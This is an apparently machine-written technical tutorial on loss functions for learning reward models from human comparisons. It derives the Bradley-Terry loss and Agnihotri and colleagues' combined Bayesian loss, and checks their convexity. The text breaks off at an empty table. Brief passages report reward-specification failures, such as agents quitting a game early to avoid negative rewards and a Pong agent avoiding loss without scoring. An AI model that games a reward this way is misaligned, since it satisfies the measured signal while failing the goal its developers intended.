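# Tractable loss functions for learning reward models from human preference comparisons

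## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is a function with adjustable parameters that takes an output and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning better outputs. The output can be a chatbot's answer, a summary, or a second or two of a simulated robot's movement. Developers build reward models mostly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a system on what people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more common. The rules of chess supply a reward, but nobody has a formula for how helpfully a chatbot answers a question.

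*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and cars in city traffic as cases where a reward formula is hard to write by hand. It also collects hand-written formulas that went wrong, including a case where agents quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Having a person judge every attempt is also impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use the model in the person's place for the rest of training. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this split is practical because fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, and developers can test the model on its own before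 training anything against it.

### Comparison data

Reward models are usually trained on a set of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater preferred the longer answer. The record contains only the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, so it doesn't show how much better the chosen one was, or why.

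Comparison formats vary slightly. Christiano and colleagues showed raters two clips of one to two seconds and let them pick one, call it a tie, or decline to compare. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that raters declined to compare. Sometimes preferences are inferred without anyone making an explicit comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained their reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and counted the story with more votes as the chosen one.

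Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested scores without rater noise, by fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward with squared error instead of using comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robotics tasks. They thought this was probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that regression on them was hard. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than a sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

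Comparisons lose some information. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes preference data as less noisy and easier to pool across raters than absolute scores, but generally less informative. The paper's method uses both kinds of data, which is one reason its loss has more parts than the standard one.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior and MAP estimate

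A small example introduces four statistical terms that recur throughout. A rater sees the same two outputs, A and B, four times and chooses A three times. The unknown is $d$, the reward of A minus the reward of B. We assume that the rater chooses A with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so $d = 0$ gives 0.5, $d = 2$ gives 0.88, and $d = -2$ gives 0.12.

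The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed choices, viewed as a function of the unknown parameter. Here it is $\sigma(d)^3\,(1-\sigma(d))$, which is largest when $\sigma(d) = 3/4$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

The *prior* is a probability distribution over $d$ that describes which values are plausible before we observe any choices. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 makes very large gaps unlikely. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and divides by a constant that makes the total probability one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over $d$ after we observe the choices.

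The *MAP estimate* (for "maximum a posteriori") is the value of $d$ at which the posterior is highest. Finding it is easiest after taking logarithms and flipping the sign, which turns the product into a sum to minimise:

$$-3\log\sigma(d) \;-\; \log(1-\sigma(d)) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3 - 4\sigma(d) = d$, so $d \approx 0.51$. At that gap, the rater would choose A 62% of the time, compared with 75% under maximum likelihood. Four choices are weak evidence, so the prior has a large effect on the estimate. With 400 choices split 300 to 100, the same prior moves the estimate only from 1.10 to 1.08.

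The constant in Bayes' rule dropped out because dividing by a constant does not move a peak. A computer can find this constant quickly when there is one unknown, but with many unknowns it is an integral over all of them at once. The slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* list it as intractable even for a model with a single number per item, and use random sampling instead. The slides also show that a normal prior becomes a squared penalty, as in the sum above. Adding $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to a loss, called L2 regularisation, is equivalent to MAP estimation with a normal prior of variance $1/\alpha$ on each parameter.

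### The choice probability, the loss and its gradient

The logistic assumption in the example is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form every item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the steps from there to the form in use today. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the reward $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

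$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting by maximum likelihood now means making the observed choices as probable as possible. Probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms add, and the loss for one comparison is

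$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss on a comparison is 0.69 if the model gives both outputs equal reward, 0.13 if it gives the chosen output 2 more than the other, and 2.13 if it gives the chosen output 2 less. If the reward is linear in some features of the output, $r = \theta^\top\phi$, training is logistic regression on the feature differences, as Liu and colleagues note, and any statistics package can run it.

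For the gradient, write $\Delta$ for $r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-e^{-\Delta}/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which simplifies to $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. The chain rule does the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(\text{chosen}) - \nabla_\theta r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

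The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the observed outcome, which is 1 because the rater chose this output, minus the predicted probability of that choice. The model therefore changes a lot after a surprising choice and very little after one it predicted with near certainty.

To illustrate one update on the PRISM pair, suppose the reward model uses two features, whether the answer is correct (1 or 0) and its length in tens of words. The Ramaphosa answer has features (1, 3.3) and the Zuma answer has (0, 0.2), a difference of (1, 3.1). We use invented current parameters $\theta = (1, -0.5)$, which add one point for a correct answer and subtract half a point for every ten words.

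- The reward difference is $1 - 0.5\times 3.1 = -0.55$, so the model ranks the pair the wrong way round.
- The predicted probability of the actual choice is $\sigma(-0.55) = 0.366$, and the loss is 1.005.
- The surprise is $1 - 0.366 = 0.634$. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters move by $0.0634 \times (1, 3.1) = (0.063, 0.197)$.
- The new parameters are $(1.063, -0.303)$. The reward difference is now 0.123, the predicted probability 0.531 and the loss 0.634.

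One step was enough to put the pair in the right order, mostly by reducing the penalty on length, because the two answers differ more in length than in correctness on these scales. One comparison cannot show whether the rater cared about length at all. Only more pairs, with short correct answers against long wrong ones, would show that.

### Two limits of the plain loss

Adding 5 to every reward changes neither the comparison probabilities nor the loss, because the fives cancel in each comparison. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore identify differences in reward but not its level, so a reward of 3.2 is informative only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt. This hardly matters for ranking answers, but it matters a good deal for fitting comparisons and numerical scores together,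 because scores do have a level. Christiano and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting and rescaling the learned rewards to have mean zero and a constant standard deviation before training on them.

The other limit concerns one-sided data. Suppose A had won all four comparisons in the earlier example. The loss is then $4\log(1+e^{-d})$, and its slope is $-4(1-\sigma(d))$, which is negative at every finite gap $d$. The loss per comparison keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Because there is no minimum, an optimiser left running will keep increasing the gap, more and more slowly, even though four wins in a row are no evidence of an infinite difference in quality.

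This case is common in language-model datasets, where most pairs occur only once and a single comparison is always one-sided. A network flexible enough to order every training pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards.

A prior keeps the estimate finite. With the standard normal prior from before, four wins out of four give the equation $4(1-\sigma(d)) = d$ and a MAP estimate of about 1.04, while forty wins out of forty give 2.65. The estimate still grows with the evidence, at a rate that depends on the width of the prior.

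### What Christiano and colleagues did in 2017

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) applied reward learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, and it already included modifications to the plain loss, such as an L2 penalty. For each network, Christiano et al. held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons (about 37%) as a validation set, and tuned the strength of the penalty until the loss on that set was 10% to 50% higher than on the training data. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the network's weights, and they chose the prior's width based on how well the network generalised rather than on beliefs about the weights.

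They also changed the choice probability. Real raters make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas under Bradley-Terry the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap $\Delta$ grows. So they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which makes the probability $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$. If the rater hits the wrong key on a pair with a gap of 6, the plain loss is about 6.0, and it would be larger for a wider gap. With the random-answer assumption, the loss is about 2.95 and can never exceed 3.0, so one mistake no longer drags down a gap that many other comparisons support. The penalty is still needed to keep the gap from growing without limit, because $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$ also rises with $\Delta$ everywhere.

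They also fitted several networks, each on a resampled copy of the data, and averaged their predictions. Raters were sent the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They called this disagreement a crude approximation to uncertainty and found that choosing pairs this way worsened performance on some tasks.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the trained agents nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward on simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. Atari games were harder. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

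### How developers train reward models now

The loss has hardly changed since. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the default objective for pairwise data, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the standard training procedure. Developers feed the prompt and response to a pretrained language model, read one number off the final token (tokens are word fragments), and minimise the pairwise loss on a fixed dataset.

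Practitioners often guard against overfitting just by stopping training early. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules for a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and found that one pass worked best. Some papers use two passes, such as *CRISP* (2026), which trains much smaller models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Stopping early limits how large the reward gaps can grow, much as a penalty would, but it leaves the implied prior unstated.

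Some developers have moved away from scalar rewards. *RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which output a number, and generative ones, which write a judgement in words. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the conventional scalar model with a generative one that uses rubrics, and reports needing only a small set of human annotations.

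Accuracy on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. Raychev and colleagues compared generative judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference labels on a fixed set of story pairs, but training with the verdict-only judges produced the better story-writing model in seven of eight matched settings. The referee was itself a learned model, and the two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

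All these variants of the scalar method still assume the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that the model is used because it gives a simple loss, and that it leaves out sources of variation in people's preferences. In that loss, the function $r$ represents both the reward that drives the rater's choices and the reward that developers want the system to pursue. If raters consistently overrate long answers, training on more comparisons only reinforces the reward for length. Christiano's 10% allowance doesn't correct this bias because it covers only random errors.

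Agnihotri and colleagues model the rater as choosing according to a personal estimate of the reward parameters, which may be wrong. They treat both this estimate and the true parameters as unknown. This raises the question of what loss follows when the rater's estimate is uncertain.

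## From the posterior to a single loss

Agnihotri and colleagues study a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one output from a set and sees a score for that output alone. The learner starts with data from a rater who has compared $N$ pairs of outputs. In RLHF, the comparisons could be a company's existing annotator judgements, and the scores could come from an automatic rater or from one user the company is adapting the system to. The loss follows from a probability model of how the comparisons and scores arise.

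### The model

Every output has a feature vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, and its true reward is $a^\top\theta$. The model makes four assumptions:

- The true reward parameters have a normal prior, $\theta\sim\mathcal N(\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$. The vector $\mu_0$ is the best guess before any data arrive, and the matrix $\Sigma_0$ sets how far from that guess $\theta$ can plausibly lie.
- The rater has a personal version of the parameters, $\vartheta\sim\mathcal N(\theta, I/\lambda^2)$. Each coordinate of $\vartheta$ misses the true value by a random error with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the rater's knowledgeability.
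- Faced with a pair, the rater makes the observed choice with probability $\sigma(\beta\,x^\top\vartheta)$, where $x$ is the feature vector of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the rater's parameters in place of the true ones. The number $\beta$ is the rater's deliberateness, and at $\beta=0$ every choice is a coin flip.
- A score for output $A$ is $R=A^\top\theta+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with mean zero and variance $v$.

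The bandit experiments default to $\lambda=100$ and $\beta=10$, which describe a well-informed and fairly consistent rater. The rater is off by about 0.01 per coordinate. When they rate one output 0.1 higher than another, they pick it 73% of the time, and this rises to 99% when the gap is 0.5.

Scores depend on $\theta$ and comparisons depend on $\vartheta$, so the two kinds of data are linked only by the assumption that $\vartheta$ is close to $\theta$. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, $\vartheta$ becomes equal to $\theta$, which is what standard Bradley-Terry training assumes. Agnihotri and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ for the case where many people supplied the comparisons and one user supplies the scores. It then measures how close that user's tastes are to the group's.

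The rater uses the same $\vartheta$ for every comparison, which makes the comparisons dependent. Suppose two outputs have equal true reward and sit one unit apart in feature space, and $\lambda=\beta=1$. The rater picks the first output with probability 0.5, but picks it twice in a row with probability about 0.29, compared with 0.25 if the choices were independent, because a rater who wrongly favours the output once will probably favour it again. Agnihotri and colleagues' formula for the posterior of $\theta$ alone multiplies one factor per comparison, as if the choices were independent given $\theta$, but under their model the choices are independent only given $\vartheta$. The loss avoids this error because it keeps $\vartheta$ as an explicit unknown.

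### From the joint posterior to the loss

Let $D$ stand for all the data, with $m$ scores and $N$ comparisons. Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior of both sets of parameters:

$$p(\theta,\vartheta\mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\;p(\vartheta\mid\theta)\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sigma(\beta\,x_n^\top\vartheta)\;\prod_{s=1}^{m}p(R_s\mid A_s,\theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ absorbs every factor that contains neither $\theta$ nor $\vartheta$. These factors are the constant in Bayes' rule, the probability that the rater was shown a particular pair of outputs, and the probability that the learner picked output $A_s$ in round $s$, which depends on the data collected by then.

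In the negative logarithm, each factor becomes one term. The prior on $\theta$ gives

$$-\ln p(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0)+\text{constant}.$$

The rater's error about $\theta$ gives the coupling term, plus a logarithm that is constant as long as $\lambda$ is known:

$$-\ln p(\vartheta\mid\theta)=\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2-d\ln\lambda+\text{constant}.$$

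For a comparison, write $c$ and $r$ for the feature vectors of the chosen and the rejected output, so that $x=c-r$. Then

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\beta c^\top\vartheta}}{e^{\beta c^\top\vartheta}+e^{\beta r^\top\vartheta}}=\ln\!\big(e^{\beta c^\top\vartheta}+e^{\beta r^\top\vartheta}\big)-\beta c^\top\vartheta=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x^\top\vartheta}\big).$$

The middle expression is the form in the paper. The right-hand one is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, with $\beta x^\top\vartheta$ as the reward gap. Finally, a score with normal noise gives

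$$-\ln p(R\mid A,\theta)=\frac{(R-A^\top\theta)^2}{2v}+\text{constant}.$$

With $v=1$, adding everything up and dropping the constants produces the combined loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\vartheta)=\tfrac12\sum_{s=1}^{m}(R_s-A_s^\top\theta)^2+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_n^\top\vartheta}\big)+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2+\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0).$$

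| Term | Assumption it comes from | Unknowns in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fit (squared errors) | Normal noise on the scores | $\theta$ |
| Preference likelihood (logarithms) | Bradley-Terry choices | $\vartheta$ |
| Coupling | Normal error in the rater's parameters | $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ |
| Prior on $\theta$ | Normal prior | $\theta$ |

Agnihotri and colleagues state this result as Lemma 5.1 and group the last two terms as the prior part. They call the sum a surrogate loss, but for known $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and unit noise, its minimum is exactly the peak of the joint posterior. They approximate only later, when they add random noise to the loss and treat the new minimum as a posterior sample.

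The model allows any noise variance $v$, but the printed loss omits $v$, so it is correct only for $v=1$. If the scores are less noisy, say with $v=0.25$, each squared error should have four times the weight it has in the printed loss.

The other detail is the sign of the preference term. In the main text of the bandit paper, Agnihotri and colleagues leave out the term's brackets, so a reader could think the logarithm has a minus sign in front of it. They include the brackets in the noisy version of the loss but get the sign wrong. Minimising that version would raise the scores of both the chosen and the rejected output. The sign is correct in the appendix proof and in the corresponding lemma of *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A later version of the bandit paper may fix the error. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*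 (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral dissertation with both papers as chapters, still lists the bandit chapter as a journal submission.

A one-feature example shows how the terms interact. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and set $\lambda=2$ and $\beta=1$. The data are one score of 1 for an output with feature value 1, and one comparison in which the chosen output has one unit more of the feature. The loss is

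$$\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\ln(1+e^{-\vartheta})+2(\theta-\vartheta)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Without the comparison, the minimum is at $\theta=\vartheta=0.5$, halfway between the score and the prior mean. With it, setting both derivatives to zero gives $\vartheta\approx0.74$ and $\theta\approx0.66$. The comparison directly affects only $\vartheta$, but the coupling term moves $\theta$ about two-thirds as far. The total loss falls from 0.724 at the old minimum to 0.678 at the new one.

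### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

A posterior is easy to work with when the prior is *conjugate* to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, with different parameters. A normal prior is conjugate to a likelihood with normal noise, so the posterior of $\theta$ is normal when the data contain only scores. Its inverse covariance is $\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_s A_sA_s^\top/v$, and its mean can be found by solving one linear system.

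In the bandit paper, Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the loss of conjugacy to $P(A_t\mid\mathcal D_{t-1})$, the probability that the learner picks output $A_t$ given the data so far. This explanation can't be right, because they also state, with their update formula (Equation 4), that this probability does not depend on $\theta$. It doesn't depend on $\theta$ because the learner has never seen $\theta$ and can act only on the data. The factor therefore drops out, as the constant in Bayes' rule does, and they discard it in the proof of Lemma 5.1.

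The comparisons make the posterior non-normal. Without them, the posterior is the normal distribution above, even if the learner's choice probabilities remain and however the learner picks its outputs. A single comparison is enough to make it non-normal, even without the scores and the learner. The negative logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, and a comparison adds the term $\ln(1+e^{-\beta x^\top\vartheta})$ to it. This term is almost a straight line where the rater's choice was surprising and almost flat where it was expected, so the sum is not a parabola.

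In the earlier example of four wins out of four, with a standard normal prior on the reward gap, the posterior peaks at about 1.04 and has a mean of about 1.10. The two would be equal if the posterior were normal. The distortion is mild here, so a normal approximation would do little harm.

Switching to another family of priors doesn't help in general. Any number of normal factors merge into one normal factor, but logistic factors merge only if they concern the same feature difference. With $N$ different pairs, the posterior keeps $N$ separate logistic factors, and no formula is known for its normalising integral.

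Given $\vartheta$, every term that contains $\theta$ is quadratic, so the $\theta$ part of that integral can be solved by hand. This leaves an integral over the $d$ coordinates of $\vartheta$. With a grid of 100 points per coordinate, a computer can manage the 100 million evaluations needed for $d=4$, the size in most of the bandit experiments, but not the $10^{40}$ needed for $d=20$. Random sampling could still explore the posterior without computing the integral, but it would need many evaluations per usable sample.

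### What the choice of offline pairs could reveal

There is a second mismatch between the bandit paper's text and its loss. Agnihotri and colleagues stress that the outputs in the offline dataset carry information about $\theta$ beyond the rater's choices, because they reflect the policy of the expert who produced them. If a skilled writer had drafted both answers in every pair, for example, an answer's presence in the dataset would be evidence of its quality, even if it lost its comparison.

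The loss has no term for this evidence. The model assumes that both outputs of a pair are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that does not depend on $\theta$, so the proof drops their probability as a constant. The loss is therefore consistent with the model, but the remark about extra information is not. The model's assumption is reasonable for most RLHF data, since the pairs usually come from a language model whose sampling does not depend on the unknown $\theta$. For data from skilled demonstrators, the loss would discard useful evidence. Using that evidence would require an explicit model of how a good demonstrator picks outputs.

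### Convexity

A convex function curves upward, or at least never downward, in every direction. Any local minimum is then a global one, and ordinary gradient methods can find it from any starting point. Agnihotri and colleagues state without proof that their loss is convex. The proof is short. Move $\theta$ in a direction $u$ and $\vartheta$ in a direction $w$ at the same time, and write $p_n=\sigma(\beta x_n^\top\vartheta)$ for the predicted probability of the $n$th choice. The second derivative of the loss along this path is

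$$\sum_{s}(A_s^\top u)^2+\beta^2\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)(x_n^\top w)^2+\lambda^2\lVert u-w\rVert^2+u^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}u.$$

None of the four parts can be negative. The last part is zero only if $u=0$, and the coupling part is then zero only if $w=0$ too. So the curvature is positive in every direction and the loss has exactly one minimum for any data, even if the comparisons are one-sided.

The proof assumes that $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are known. Agnihotri and colleagues note that an unknown $\beta$ makes the loss non-convex, and they estimate $\beta$ separately before plugging it in. The loss is non-convex because $\beta$ and $\vartheta$ enter the preference term as a product. Let $g=x^\top\vartheta$ be the rater's reward gap for a comparison. The preference loss is 0.69 at both $\beta=4$, $g=0$ and $\beta=0$, $g=-4$, but it is 4.02 at their midpoint, $\beta=2$, $g=-2$. A convex function never rises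 above the straight line between two of its points, so its value at the midpoint could be at most 0.69.

An unknown $\lambda$ causes a worse problem. The term $-d\ln\lambda$ could be ignored while $\lambda$ was constant, but now it affects the minimisation. If $\vartheta=\theta$, the coupling term is zero and the loss falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. Minimising the loss would therefore treat every rater as perfectly informed, whatever the data.

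The loss does not depend on the number of available outputs. It has $2d$ unknowns and one data term for each score and each comparison. With four features, 20 comparisons and 99 scores, the computer minimises over 8 numbers and sums 119 data terms, whether the learner can choose among ten outputs or a million. This is what Agnihotri and colleagues mean when they say the method extends to infinitely many outputs.

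The claim applies only to the fitting step. After each fit, the learner must still find the output with the highest estimated reward, and if the outputs are a long unstructured list, it must check every one. Convexity also relies on rewards being linear in $\theta$. If a neural network computes the reward from raw text, the same four terms still define a loss, but it can have many local minima.

### The loss for trajectories

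In a long conversation, a user may know only at the end whether the exchange went well. For such cases, Agnihotri and colleagues extend the model in their 2026 paper from single outputs to trajectories, which are sequences of $H$ states and actions. After each action, the environment moves to a random new state with unknown transition probabilities $\eta$. A trajectory's feature vector is the sum of its steps' feature vectors, and its reward is still linear in $\theta$. The rater's parameters $\beta$ and $\lambda$ work as before.

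The online phase has no scores. In each episode the learner runs two trajectories and the rater picks one, so the squared errors give way to further Bradley-Terry terms. With $x_n$ for the feature difference in an offline comparison and $x_t$ for that in an online one, the loss is

$$\sum_{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_n^\top\vartheta}\big)+\sum_{t}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_t^\top\vartheta}\big)+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2+\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0)+\mathcal L_\eta,$$

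where the new part concerns only the transitions:

$$\mathcal L_\eta=-\sum_{\text{transitions}}\ln\eta_{s,a,s'}-\sum_{s,a,s'}(\alpha_{s'}-1)\ln\eta_{s,a,s'}.$$

Here $\eta_{s,a,s'}$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The first sum is the negative log-probability of the transitions the learner observed. The second comes from a Dirichlet prior with parameters $\alpha$, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.

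Since $\mathcal L_\eta$ shares no unknowns with the other terms, we can minimise it separately and in closed form. If every $\alpha_{s'}$ is at least 1, the estimated probability of moving to $s'$ from a given state and action is proportional to the number of observed moves to $s'$ plus $\alpha_{s'}-1$. For example, if an action led to one state 7 times and to another 3 times, the estimates are 0.70 and 0.30 with a flat prior ($\alpha=1$), and 0.67 and 0.33 with $\alpha=2$.

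The Dirichlet prior is conjugate to such counts, so the full posterior of $\eta$ is also available. It is another Dirichlet distribution, with the counts added to $\alpha$. Updating $\eta$ therefore takes only addition, although Agnihotri and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that loss of conjugacy makes the updates of both $\theta$ and $\eta$ difficult. They are right about $\theta$, because of the logistic choices.

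Their lemma also counts only the transitions from the online phase. The proof treats the probability of the offline trajectories as a constant, although it depends on $\eta$. An earlier formula in the paper even uses those trajectories to learn $\eta$. In the accompanying text, the counts come from all trajectories, which is correct. The first sum in $\mathcal L_\eta$ should therefore run over offline transitions too.

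Dropping the scores has a larger consequence for the reward parameters. No data term contains $\theta$ any more, so only the coupling term and the prior determine it. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives

$$\theta=\big(\lambda^2I+\Sigma_0^{-1}\big)^{-1}\big(\lambda^2\vartheta+\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\big),$$

a weighted average of the rater's parameters and the prior mean. For $\mu_0=0$ and $\Sigma_0=I$, this is $\theta=\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}\vartheta$, a shrunken copy of $\vartheta$ that ranks all trajectories exactly as the rater does. Substituting the general formula back into the loss leaves the Bradley-Terry loss for $\vartheta$ with a normal prior of covariance $\Sigma_0+I/\lambda^2$.

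The trajectory version therefore has the same weakness as plain Bradley-Terry training. A rater's bias towards length carries over into $\theta$ unless the prior already assigns low probability to values of $\theta$ that reward length. In the bandit version, the scores can correct the bias because they depend on $\theta$ directly.

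## The reward-fit term: learning from numerical scores

Scores enter the combined loss through half the sum of squared errors, $\tfrac12\sum_s(R_s-A_s^\top\theta)^2$, which is the loss of ordinary linear regression. Minimizing this term alone would give the reward parameters whose predictions are closest to the scores. In the combined loss, the term's weight determines how much the scores count relative to the comparisons, and the right weight depends on how noisy the scores are.

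### How the noise sets the weight

If the scores have normal noise with variance $v$, the negative log-probability of $m$ scores is

$$\frac{1}{2v}\sum_{s=1}^{m}(R_s-A_s^\top\theta)^2+\frac m2\ln(2\pi v).$$

For a known $v$, the last part is a constant and drops out. Setting $v=1$ then gives the term in the combined loss.

In the gradient, a single score pulls $\theta$ along $A$ with strength $(R-A^\top\theta)/v$, which grows in proportion to the error and shrinks as $v$ increases. A comparison pulls $\vartheta$ along $x$ with strength $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the choice, and this never exceeds $\beta$. Take $\beta=1$ and features of size 1. With $v=1$, a score that misses the prediction by 4 points pulls four times as hard as the most surprising comparison could. With $v=4$, the two pull equally hard. A few mistyped scores can therefore distort the fit more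 than a few wrong clicks, especially if the assumed noise is too small.

Fixing $v=1$ also makes the result depend on the rating scale. Suppose a developer divides ratings on a 0–4 scale by 4 to put them between 0 and 1. The squared errors shrink by a factor of 16, while the preference term stays the same if $\beta$ is multiplied by 4. Keeping $v=1$ then means assuming that the noise has a standard deviation of four points on the original scale, which is the scale's full width.

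One way to estimate $v$ is to have several people score the same output independently. The variance of their scores estimates the noise in one rating, and averaging $k$ ratings divides that variance by $k$. Another way is to treat $v$ as unknown and keep the logarithm in the loss. The value of $v$ that minimizes the loss is then the mean squared error of the fit. This works when there are many more scores than parameters, but if a network reproduces every score exactly, $v$ goes to zero and the scores get unlimited weight.

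### What scores add to comparisons

Scores can determine the overall level of the reward, which comparisons cannot. Suppose every feature vector contains a 1, so that one coordinate of $\theta$ is a baseline added to every reward. If the prior treats the coordinates as independent, the baseline's estimate stays at its prior mean regardless of the number of comparisons, but scores depend on the baseline directly. For example, if two answers score 0.5 and 1 out of 4, the model can learn that both are poor. Without the constant feature, the linear model's zero point is fixed by assumption, because an output whose features are all zero gets a reward of zero.

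Scores also set the unit in which reward is measured. Choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ and the reward gap only through their product, so a gap of 1 with $\beta=1$ and a gap of 0.1 with $\beta=10$ both give a 73% chance of picking the better output. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these two cases. But if we know from scores that the gap is 0.1, and a well-informed rater picks the better output 73% of the time, then $\beta$ must be about 10.

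Finally, scores give evidence about $\theta$ directly, not through the rater's $\vartheta$. Even unlimited comparisons could at best reveal $\vartheta$ exactly, and $\vartheta$ is a noisy measurement of $\theta$, with variance $1/\lambda^2$ per coordinate. With a single feature, knowing $\vartheta$ exactly gives as much information about $\theta$ as $\lambda^2v$ scores of outputs with feature value 1. For $v=1$, that is four scores when $\lambda=2$. It is 10,000 when $\lambda=100$, the default in the bandit experiments, so this limit hardly matters there.

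This independence depends on where the scores come from. Agnihotri and colleagues describe automatic raters as reward models that developers typically train on preference data. If annotators overrate long answers, an automatic rater trained on their choices will probably do the same. Its scores then follow $\vartheta$, but the loss treats them as direct evidence about $\theta$, so collecting more of them increases the model's confidence in the biased estimate. Because such a rater is trained on comparisons, its zero point is also arbitrary. Scores from an individual user, the paper's other use case, do not have this problem.

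### A case where scores and comparisons disagree

Let $\theta$ be the reward for each extra hundred words in an answer. A user gives a score of $-1$ to each of four answers with feature value 1. Earlier, a rater compared ten pairs whose answers differed by a hundred words and chose the longer answer eight times. With $\beta=1$, $\lambda=2$ and a standard normal prior on $\theta$, the loss is

$$\frac2v(1+\theta)^2+8\ln(1+e^{-\vartheta})+2\ln(1+e^{\vartheta})+2(\theta-\vartheta)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2.$$

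Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations, which a computer solves at once:

$$\frac4v(1+\theta)+4(\theta-\vartheta)+\theta=0,\qquad 10\,\sigma(\vartheta)-8+4(\vartheta-\theta)=0.$$

| Noise standard deviation $\sqrt v$ | $\theta$ from scores alone | $\theta$ from both | $\vartheta$ from both |
|---|---|---|---|
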